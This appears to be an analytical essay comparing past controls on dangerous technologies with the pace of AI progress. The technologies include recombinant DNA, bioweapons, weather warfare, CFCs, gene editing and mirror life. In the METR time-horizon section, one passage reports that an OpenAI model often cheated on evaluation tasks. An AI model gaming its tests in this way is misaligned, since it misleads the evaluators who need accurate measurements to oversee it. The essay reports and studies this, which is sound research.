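States have accepted binding rules and foreign inspectors for nuclear technology, so critics are wrong to say that they never will for a powerful technology. The record gives much more support to critics who say that states will not hand such a technology to an international owner. Signore Galilei similarly concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly.

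Partial control also came late. The NPT entered into force almost 26 years after Bohr's memorandum to Roosevelt. The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, doubling about every 16 months or faster. The treaty set no limit on the arsenals of countries that already had the bomb, but it could still restrain the bomb's spread because so few countries had built one by 1970.

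Nuclear inspectors also had advantages that inspectors of other technologies might lack. Bombs require scarce material and large plants, governments controlled most of the early work, and people had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Later proposals treat advanced AI chips as a similar bottleneck, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead AI development, the technology is already in use around the world, and its risks are harder to see.

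Even the exceptions have done less harm than they might with another technology. Four countries acquired lasting arsenals outside the treaty's rules, and fear of retaliation has so far helped keep them from using the weapons. That fear would not prevent the accidental release of a pathogen.

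## Controls on biology, weather modification and ozone-destroying chemicals

Most dangerous technologies lack the bottlenecks that helped nuclear inspectors. Bacteria grow in ordinary laboratories, and any air force can seed clouds. Governments and scientists have still tried to control such technologies, with mixed results. CFCs have nearly disappeared, but a secret Soviet weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. The table gives the dates for six cases, though some of the starting points are debatable, as they were for asbestos and PCBs.

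| Technology | Discovery or warning | First broad rule | Delay | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | June 1973, biologists raise the alarm | June 1976, American research guidelines | 3 years | Local committees and research funders |
| Biological weapons | June 1925, treaty against their use in war | March 1975, ban on possession | 50 years | Complaints to the UN Security Council |
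| Hostile weather modification | June 1955, von Neumann's essay | October 1978, ENMOD treaty | 23 years | Complaints to the UN Security Council |
| CFCs | June 1974, paper in *Nature* | January 1989, Montreal Protocol | 14½ years | National reports and air measurements |
| Heritable gene editing | 2012, CRISPR | None worldwide | Continuing | Each country's own regulators |
| Mirror life | 1992, first warning | None worldwide | Continuing | Research funders |

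### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 American biologists put DNA from other organisms into bacteria, which copied it each time they divided. This technique, recombinant DNA, is the basis of genetic engineering. Scientists at a conference that June worried about what the altered bacteria might do, and some feared that a gut bacterium carrying tumour-virus genes could escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance or DNA from animal viruses.

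Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, calls the response "remarkably swift". No law or inspectors enforced the pause, but as far as anyone knows, nobody broke it. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions to match the estimated risk of each experiment. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as bacteria too feeble to live outside the laboratory.

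According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, these recommendations became the model for the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research. For riskier experiments, the NIH guidelines of June 1976 required strains in which no more than one cell in 100 million could pass on the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions. The rules also required physical barriers, because a spill of a billion such cells could still leave about ten able to pass on the DNA.

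Tests then made the danger look much smaller. The usual laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* colonised the human gut poorly, and mice that ate bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus did not become infected. NIH began to loosen its guidelines in 1978, and within about five years most experiments were exempt. In October 1982 American regulators approved insulin from modified bacteria, about nine years after the first experiments.

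There was probably no disaster for the pause to prevent. But it is evidence against the common worry that nobody will ever remove early controls. Conditions were also unusually favourable, since only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and everyone expected to resume soon. Even so, in 1977 a San Francisco group racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though most said they would follow them.

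### Biological weapons

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, came into force a month after the meeting. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited their use in war, but many governments had reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

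The Biological Weapons Convention covers germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if they have no peaceful justification. It applied to genetically engineered germs from the start, even though it was written before anyone could make them. A rule based on purpose does not go out of date whenever techniques change, so it is a good answer to part of the pacing problem.

Purposes are hard to verify, however. The same steel tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and the convention provides no inspectors to check which it is used for. A state that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar while their government was setting up a network of nominally civilian laboratories, later called Biopreparat, to apply the new genetics to weapons.

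In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause, but they had no right to visit, and Russia did not admit it until 1992. False accusations were also hard to settle. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia, where villagers had reported a "yellow rain". Most outside scientists who studied the samples concluded that they were bee droppings.

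Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet programme. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors had far more power in Iraq than any treaty is likely to provide, and they still needed four years to get the government to admit that it had made biological weapons. But inspections would have forced Soviet leaders to hide much more. The Sverdlovsk leak might have exposed the programme if foreign doctors could have examined the victims straight away.

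The convention has had some success. The United States destroyed its stocks, nearly 190 states have joined, and no government openly defends having these weapons. But a single defector could cause the danger, so compliance by most members offers little reassurance when one of the two largest military powers is cheating on an enormous scale.

### Weather as a weapon

Von Neumann feared in 1955 that climate control would lead to forms of warfare nobody had yet imagined. Nine years earlier, in November 1946, Vincent Schaefer, a researcher at General Electric, had produced snow by dropping dry ice into a cloud from an aeroplane. The American military tried cloud seeding in the Vietnam War about twenty years after Schaefer's experiment. Between 1967 and 1972, it flew more than 2,600 seeding missions over the supply routes through Laos, hoping to lengthen the monsoon and wash out the roads. Intelligence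 officers estimated that rainfall had risen by up to 30 percent in some places, but nobody knew how much rain would have fallen without the seeding.

The programme was secret until journalists exposed it. The Pentagon confirmed it to a Senate committee in 1974. The following year the United States and the Soviet Union proposed identical drafts of a treaty, which became the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD). States began signing it in May 1977. It prohibits hostile changes to the environment whose effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season, so a brief and local attack might still be legal. Complaints go to the Security Council, as under the Biological Weapons Convention.

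No state has ever made a formal complaint under ENMOD, probably mainly because weather makes a poor weapon. An army cannot rely on producing rain when it wants it, and the rain may also fall on its own troops. The treaty may deserve some credit too.

Peaceful use has spread widely. At least 50 countries now use weather-modifying technology, according to *Regulating the unknown*, an undated page from the United Nations Development Programme, and China has the largest programme. The page also mentions a suggestion that ENMOD, which has 78 parties, could police this activity. ENMOD seems badly suited to this because it expressly allows peaceful modification.

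That gap matters more for solar geoengineering, cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so. Published estimates put a starting programme at a few billion dollars a year, so many governments could afford one alone, and it would affect every country. A government would presumably describe the project as protection against warming, which would put it outside ENMOD.

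According to UNDP, some researchers want a global ban on solar geoengineering because nobody knows how the atmosphere would respond, while others doubt that nations would agree on whether to use it. The second view has some recent support, since governments at the UN Environment Assembly in early 2024 could not agree even to set up an expert group on the subject. Mexico had already announced a national ban after an American start-up released balloons containing sulphur dioxide there.

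Solar geoengineering is a classic case for global rules because one country could impose it on all the others. The others would have time to object, because the reflective particles fall out of the atmosphere within a year or two. A government would have to keep thousands of flights going, which other countries could see by satellite. The irreversible harm would come later, if a programme ran for decades while greenhouse gases built up and then stopped suddenly. Most of the warming it had masked would then arrive within a few years.

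### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

CFCs did not burn, were barely toxic and worked well in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields living things from ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

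The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when the evidence that they damaged the ozone layer was still mostly theoretical, and a few other countries did the same. World production soon recovered as other uses grew. In 1985, governments signed a framework convention that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and took effect in January 1989.

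The Montreal Protocol at first required only a freeze in CFC production, followed by a cut of half by the end of the century. But its parties can vote by a large majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every party without another round of ratification. Within five years they had replaced the cut with a complete phase-out, due by 1996 in rich countries. Poorer countries got longer deadlines and money from a common fund.

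Trade measures made it expensive to stay out of the treaty. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or sell CFCs to them, and later stopped importing refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them. A country that refused to join would have lost most of its export market for such goods. Trade measures partly solve the problem of states that will not sign, because each new member shrinks the market outside the treaty. Every UN member has now joined.

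Compliance checks rely on national reports of production and trade, and measurements of the atmosphere provide an independent test. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although official production was close to zero. Other researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 percent of the rise to eastern China, where factories had apparently used the gas to make insulating foam. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

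The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for so long. CFC-12, one of the most common, has an average lifetime of about 100 years, so 50 years after emissions stop, e^(−50/100), or about 61 percent, of it is still there. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level in about 2066, 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

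The Montreal Protocol is probably the best evidence that global regulation can work, but it succeeded against a danger that builds up gradually. Illegal factories ran for several years before anyone traced them, and the ozone layer could withstand their emissions. If a single leak could have destroyed the layer, the same treaty with the same level of compliance would have failed.

### Gene editing

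CRISPR, a tool that researchers adapted from bacteria in 2012, made changing genes much cheaper and easier. According to *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*, in April 2015 a research group reported editing human embryos that could not have developed, and on 26 November 2018 a scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. The scientist, He Jiankui, had altered a gene in twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV.

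He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies about 77 months after the first paper on CRISPR gene editing, close to the 80 months between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima. The bomb took a government and $2 billion, whereas He's work took a small team and some fertility doctors.

*The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* notes that Chinese guidelines already prohibited what He Jiankui did. But nobody was checking, and the world learned of the experiment only after the births. A third edited child came from the same project. According to *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*, a court in Shenzhen convicted He and two others in December 2019 of practising medicine without a licence. He spent three years in prison. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in its own right from March 2021.

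Scientists agreed that He Jiankui had acted wrongly but disagreed about what should follow. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the organisers of a summit in Hong Kong, who thought the risks too great for clinical trials but wanted to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards them. Other prominent researchers, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of CRISPR's inventors, called for a moratorium. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee said it would be irresponsible for anyone to proceed but did not recommend a moratorium.

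There is still no worldwide treaty on heritable gene editing, although a European convention from the 1990s forbids it in about thirty countries. Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) counted 75 countries that prohibited the practice, five of them with exceptions, and none that explicitly permitted it. In July 2026 Japan outlawed the implantation of edited embryos, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*.

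Meanwhile, gene editing of human embryos is improving. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes new work on embryos at the single-cell stage. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company that aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. If it succeeds, some of the bans may be relaxed, as the recombinant DNA rules were.

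National laws may be enough to control heritable gene editing. An edited child in one country does not endanger people in another, and any inherited change would take generations to spread. Parents could travel to a permissive country for treatment, which weakens a ban but does not make it useless. Heritable gene editing shows how fast biology can go from discovery to use and how little unenforced guidelines achieve, but it only weakly supports the claim that such technology needs a global regulator.

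### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because too many molecules would have to flip at once, but scientists might be able to build one in a laboratory.

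*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explained why mirror bacteria could be so dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might multiply inside people, animals and plants without triggering much of a response. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and most predators might not be able to eat them. They could still find food, since some common bacteria can live only on nutrients that have no handedness. The 38 scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

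They also explained why the Asilomar precautions would not be enough. Researchers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a chemical not found in nature, but the bacterium might evolve out of that dependence. Once it existed, somebody could also remove the safeguard fairly easily. New drugs might protect some patients, but nobody could treat the world's forests and oceans.

All this is a forecast based on experiments with mirror molecules and on what biologists know about infection. The Collingridge dilemma is unusually severe here because the direct test would be to build the organism, which is what the scientists want to prevent. Adamala and colleagues therefore reversed the usual burden of proof and recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

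Scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, according to Ireland (2026) in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it could be created in ten to thirty years. Hardly anyone acted on the warning for 27 years, and the European Union, the United States and China all funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019.

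Things have moved faster since December 2024. In February, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) accepted that mirror life could plausibly be catastrophic and identified few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity. In March, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that the ability to make it was growing, because laboratories had already built mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material. Ireland found no research group known to be trying to build a whole mirror organism.

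The first substantial government rule came on 20 July 2026, 19 months after the scientists' appeal, about half the time the AI Act took to enter into force. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms and for other experiments that make germs more dangerous. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. But the policy covers only federally funded research, and it notes that stopping all such research would need further legislation. In September, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, reported that no government had yet banned mirror-life research by law.

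The policy has also shown how a broad rule can restrict the wrong researchers. In 2025, under an earlier order, the American government suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Huxiu quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long supported tighter controls but thinks the policy's vague wording could make it too lax or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that closing down whole categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

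A global agreement is further off. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could lead to stronger government action. Several American funders have ruled out paying for mirror life. But Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on possible misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. At a meeting described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation, argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework.

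Whether there is enough time depends on which forecast is right. The Montreal Protocol took effect fourteen and a half years after the 1974 warning. At that pace, counting from the scientists' appeal in December 2024, a treaty on mirror life would take effect in the middle of 2039. That would be about seventeen years early if the organism is thirty years away, but about two and a half years late if it is ten years away. A late treaty might be no better than none, because the organism would spread by itself and nobody could recall it.

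Checking would also be difficult. Adamala and colleagues suggested monitoring purchases of mirror-image building blocks for DNA, which somebody would need in quantity to assemble a genome. This resembles control of uranium, except that chemists can make the building blocks themselves. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports a possible way to detect mirror life. That would help people discover a release early, but only after somebody had made the organism.

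### What separated success from failure

Four conditions seem to have helped: few producers, available substitutes, visible violations and low military value. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Technology | Few producers | Substitutes | Visible violations | Military value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Weakened bacteria | Partly, through publications | Not yet clear | Pause held, then rules relaxed |
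| Biological weapons | Few states, but small plants are enough | Other weapons | No | Disputed | Wide acceptance, massive Soviet cheating |
| Weather warfare | Several air forces | Other weapons | Large operations only | Low | No known breach |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, within a few years | Yes, in the air | Low | Almost complete phase-out |
| Heritable gene editing | No | Embryo screening, for most couples | No | Low | One known breach, three children |
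| Mirror life | Yes, for now | Ordinary chemistry | Probably not | Unclear | Nobody has made it |

He Jiankui's experiment went ahead despite its low military value, and the Soviet Union cheated even though few states had the capability. Both violators could expect to stay hidden, at least until they chose to speak. Visibility therefore looks like the most important of the four conditions, and the CFC case supports this, since the Chinese factories stopped once scientists had traced the gas to them. But six cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions reliably, particularly as CFCs met all four.

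Governments can also make violations easier to detect. The foam factories could be traced only because scientists had been running monitoring instruments for decades. The convention on biological weapons has no equivalent monitoring.

### Whether restraint only works for unattractive technology

These controls seem to have held mostly where people had little to give up. The United States abandoned germ weapons when it already had nuclear ones. Air forces gave up rainmaking, which they could not rely on. The case against mirror bacteria depends partly on chemists being able to make useful mirror molecules without them. None of the six cases shows a state giving up something it considered vital to its security or economy when no replacement was in sight, and advocates of a ban on a very valuable technology should not cite them as evidence that a state would do so.

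CFCs are the obvious problem for the sceptic, since they were profitable, useful and used in products worldwide. One reply is that rich countries gained by giving them up. American officials estimated that the protocol's benefits to the United States, mostly from skin cancers avoided, would exceed its costs by more than a hundred to one. But the cost was low partly because of regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back research on substitutes around 1980, when new limits seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as they became likely again. A technology's attractiveness depends on the alternatives, and companies develop alternatives faster when they expect regulation.

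A technology's unattractiveness can prevent its use only if everybody finds it unattractive. American officials decided that germ weapons were not worth having, but Soviet officials built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Most geneticists had no wish to edit a baby in 2018, but one did. When a single defector can do the damage, a rule is useful even if nearly everyone would have behaved well without it, because it is meant for the few who would not.

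The group that called for limits on mirror life included researchers who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, which is some evidence that people will hold back from a technology they want. They gave up a research goal, but did not yet have a product or income to lose. Decisions about the steps just before a mirror organism are harder. WHO notes that some scientists think nobody should make mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes are the machines that build a cell's proteins, and a mirror version might produce long-lasting medicines much more cheaply than chemists can, but it would also supply one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make. Scientists have not agreed on whether to ask drug developers to give up that benefit.

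## How fast AI has improved and spread

AI is much harder to hold back than mirror bacteria because companies, armies and ordinary people already want it. It also fits the argument's first two premises better than most technologies. The computing power behind it doubles in less than a year, and rivals have recently matched leading models within about seven months of their release. Workplaces and laboratories have changed more slowly, and some researchers think they always will.

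### Computing power and its cost

The nine-month doubling time in the earlier calculations comes from an October 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how fast the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing. Epoch AI also found hints that growth is still slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since the data include no sales of Nvidia's newest chips. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has grown slightly faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024 by Epoch AI's count.

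Most of the growth in AI supercomputer performance comes from spending more money, not from better chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) examined 500 machines from 2019 to 2025 and found that performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost doubled every year. Performance therefore grew 2.52-fold a year, and performance per dollar rose about 26 percent a year (2.52/2 = 1.26). The leading machine in March 2025 cost $7 billion. If the cost kept doubling every year, the leading machine of 2035 would cost about $7 trillion.

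Spending on AI data centers is very unlikely to keep doubling every year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were together on course to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. They can borrow for a while, but they can't double their borrowing every year. Growth in computing power will therefore probably slow, but a slowdown in the 2030s would come too late to help a legislature that starts drafting a law now.

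### How long a task AI can finish

Capability needs its own measure because more computing power does not automatically produce more of it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses the length of tasks. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time.

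*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a similar doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, but about 131 days for models released since 2023. Over 40 months, the time the AI Act took, the horizon would grow more than 70-fold at the slower rate and more than 600-fold at the faster one.

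The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

However, doubling the horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement in the model, while growing from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more. Some of the faster growth since 2023 may come from models crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, though the horizon has continued to lengthen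 beyond it.

The latest models are also becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated on its tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

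### Points, odds and percentages

Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, progress looks like a straight line. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step before answering. Models without such reasoning had been gaining 6 points a year.

A straight line seems to contradict exponential growth, but the index uses a logistic scale. If C is a model's capability, D a test's difficulty and a the test's sensitivity to capability, then the model's odds on that test, its score divided by the share it gets wrong, are

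**e^(a(C − D))**

Every extra point multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the odds grow exponentially when points rise steadily. Whether AI capability grows exponentially therefore depends on whether it is measured in points or odds, and neither is obviously the right measure of danger.

The trend since 2024 gave a best score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent range of roughly 164 to 174. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days, which makes it less likely that the score was a lucky outlier.

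On individual tests, models can go from failure to near mastery in months. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules and goals. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on the release. Some of a system's ability evidently depends on the software around the model, which developers can improve without training a new model. In mathematics, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that scores on the hardest tier rose from under 10 percent in early 2026 to 88 percent a few months later.

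These scores cannot be used to calculate a doubling time, because they stop at 100 percent. They are more useful for showing how quickly models can pass a threshold. A regulator who waited until models scored even 10 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to start drafting a rule would have had at most a few months before they passed 70 percent.

### AI that does AI research

Progress could speed up further if AI does the research that improves AI. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the tasks that the company's researchers hand to AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

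Researchers were also learning which tasks to give the agents, so the models may have improved less than these figures suggest. Performance also varied widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement. They said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that an AI coding tool had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

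Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, weighted by human working time, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude also produced some of the ratings used in the estimate.

A simple formula shows how much this might speed up research. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and everything else takes as long as before, research goes faster by a factor of

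**1/(1 − f)**

With AI doing 26 percent of the work, research is only 1.35 times as fast. Even if AI did 90 percent, research would be only ten times as fast, because people would still have to do the last tenth. The slowest remaining step therefore limits the speed of research more as AI takes over the others.

Measured progress has sped up by a factor of more than 1.35. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the increase. If so, AI must also be speeding up much of the work that it does not lead, or letting researchers run more experiments. But the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

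Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment to mean that AI capable of full recursive self-improvement (RSI) may be less than a year away. He stresses METR's finding that nothing yet seems to be holding the acceleration back. Outsiders cannot check this finding because Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In its September instalment, OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its figures for agents because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

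Even the present acceleration matters if it lasts. If the exponential rate of improvement doubles, a technology that would have improved tenfold while lawmakers worked on a law would improve a hundredfold in the same time.

### Products, copies and attacks

The time from an AI research result to a product depends on where the count starts, as it did for Lynn's innovations. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017. Google was using a transformer in its search engine 28 months after that, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 65 months after. But new versions of a working product come much faster. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after long safety testing.

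Inside an AI company, the lag between invention and use can be close to zero because researchers use new models before anyone else has access. METR's estimate for Anthropic includes these unreleased models. A rule that applies only when a company starts selling a model would therefore miss the model's first practical use, which is also the use most likely to speed up AI development.

Rivals soon catch up. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare each of four Chinese models with the first model anywhere to score at least as high. DeepSeek and Moonshot published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for the first three Chinese models in the table, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify those models.

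| Chinese model | Score and release | First model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7, January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1, November 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2, January 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3, July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

Each score is uncertain by a couple of points, or about two months of progress, and a model that does well on tests may be less useful in practice. The lag behind American companies' unreleased models is also longer. Still, a lag of four to seven months is much shorter than the 3.4 years that new products of the 1970s and 1980s had before competitors arrived. A country that regulates only its own leading companies gains perhaps half a year before it needs rules for foreign models, and nobody can recall a model once people have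 downloaded it.

Attackers may be even faster. When a developer fixes a software flaw, attackers can learn from the fix where the flaw was. The security company Mandiant found in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time from a fix to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. These averages exclude flaws that nobody attacked, which are the majority.

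A case from October 2026 shows that even a very short lag may be of little help in judging the damage. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would attack before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

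Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. But SC Media UK, in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), knew of no mass exploitation. Quick fixes and closed websites may have prevented the wider harm people feared, or attackers may have been quietly choosing their targets. Defenders had used AI to find the flaws first, so the speed that worried people had also given defenders a chance to respond.

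### Why effects may come slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's capabilities are a poor guide to its effects. Companies have to turn a model into reliable products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Each step happens at its own pace, and the last is usually the slowest. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. People are usually, and rightly, slower still to trust a new system where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

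If this is right, society has much more time to respond than the growth figures for chips and test scores suggest. Governments would have decades to see how AI affects jobs or schools, and could adjust their laws as they went. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build powerful AI. They think such restrictions would concentrate power and probably fail.

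Progress in 2026 was very fast, but it has not overturned this view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously. They still think that the speed of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's results on judgement support them.

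Early adoption data also fit the argument. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), found that 39 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, a faster start than the personal computer or the internet had. Yet they estimated that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Use has grown since then, but trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a job around one.

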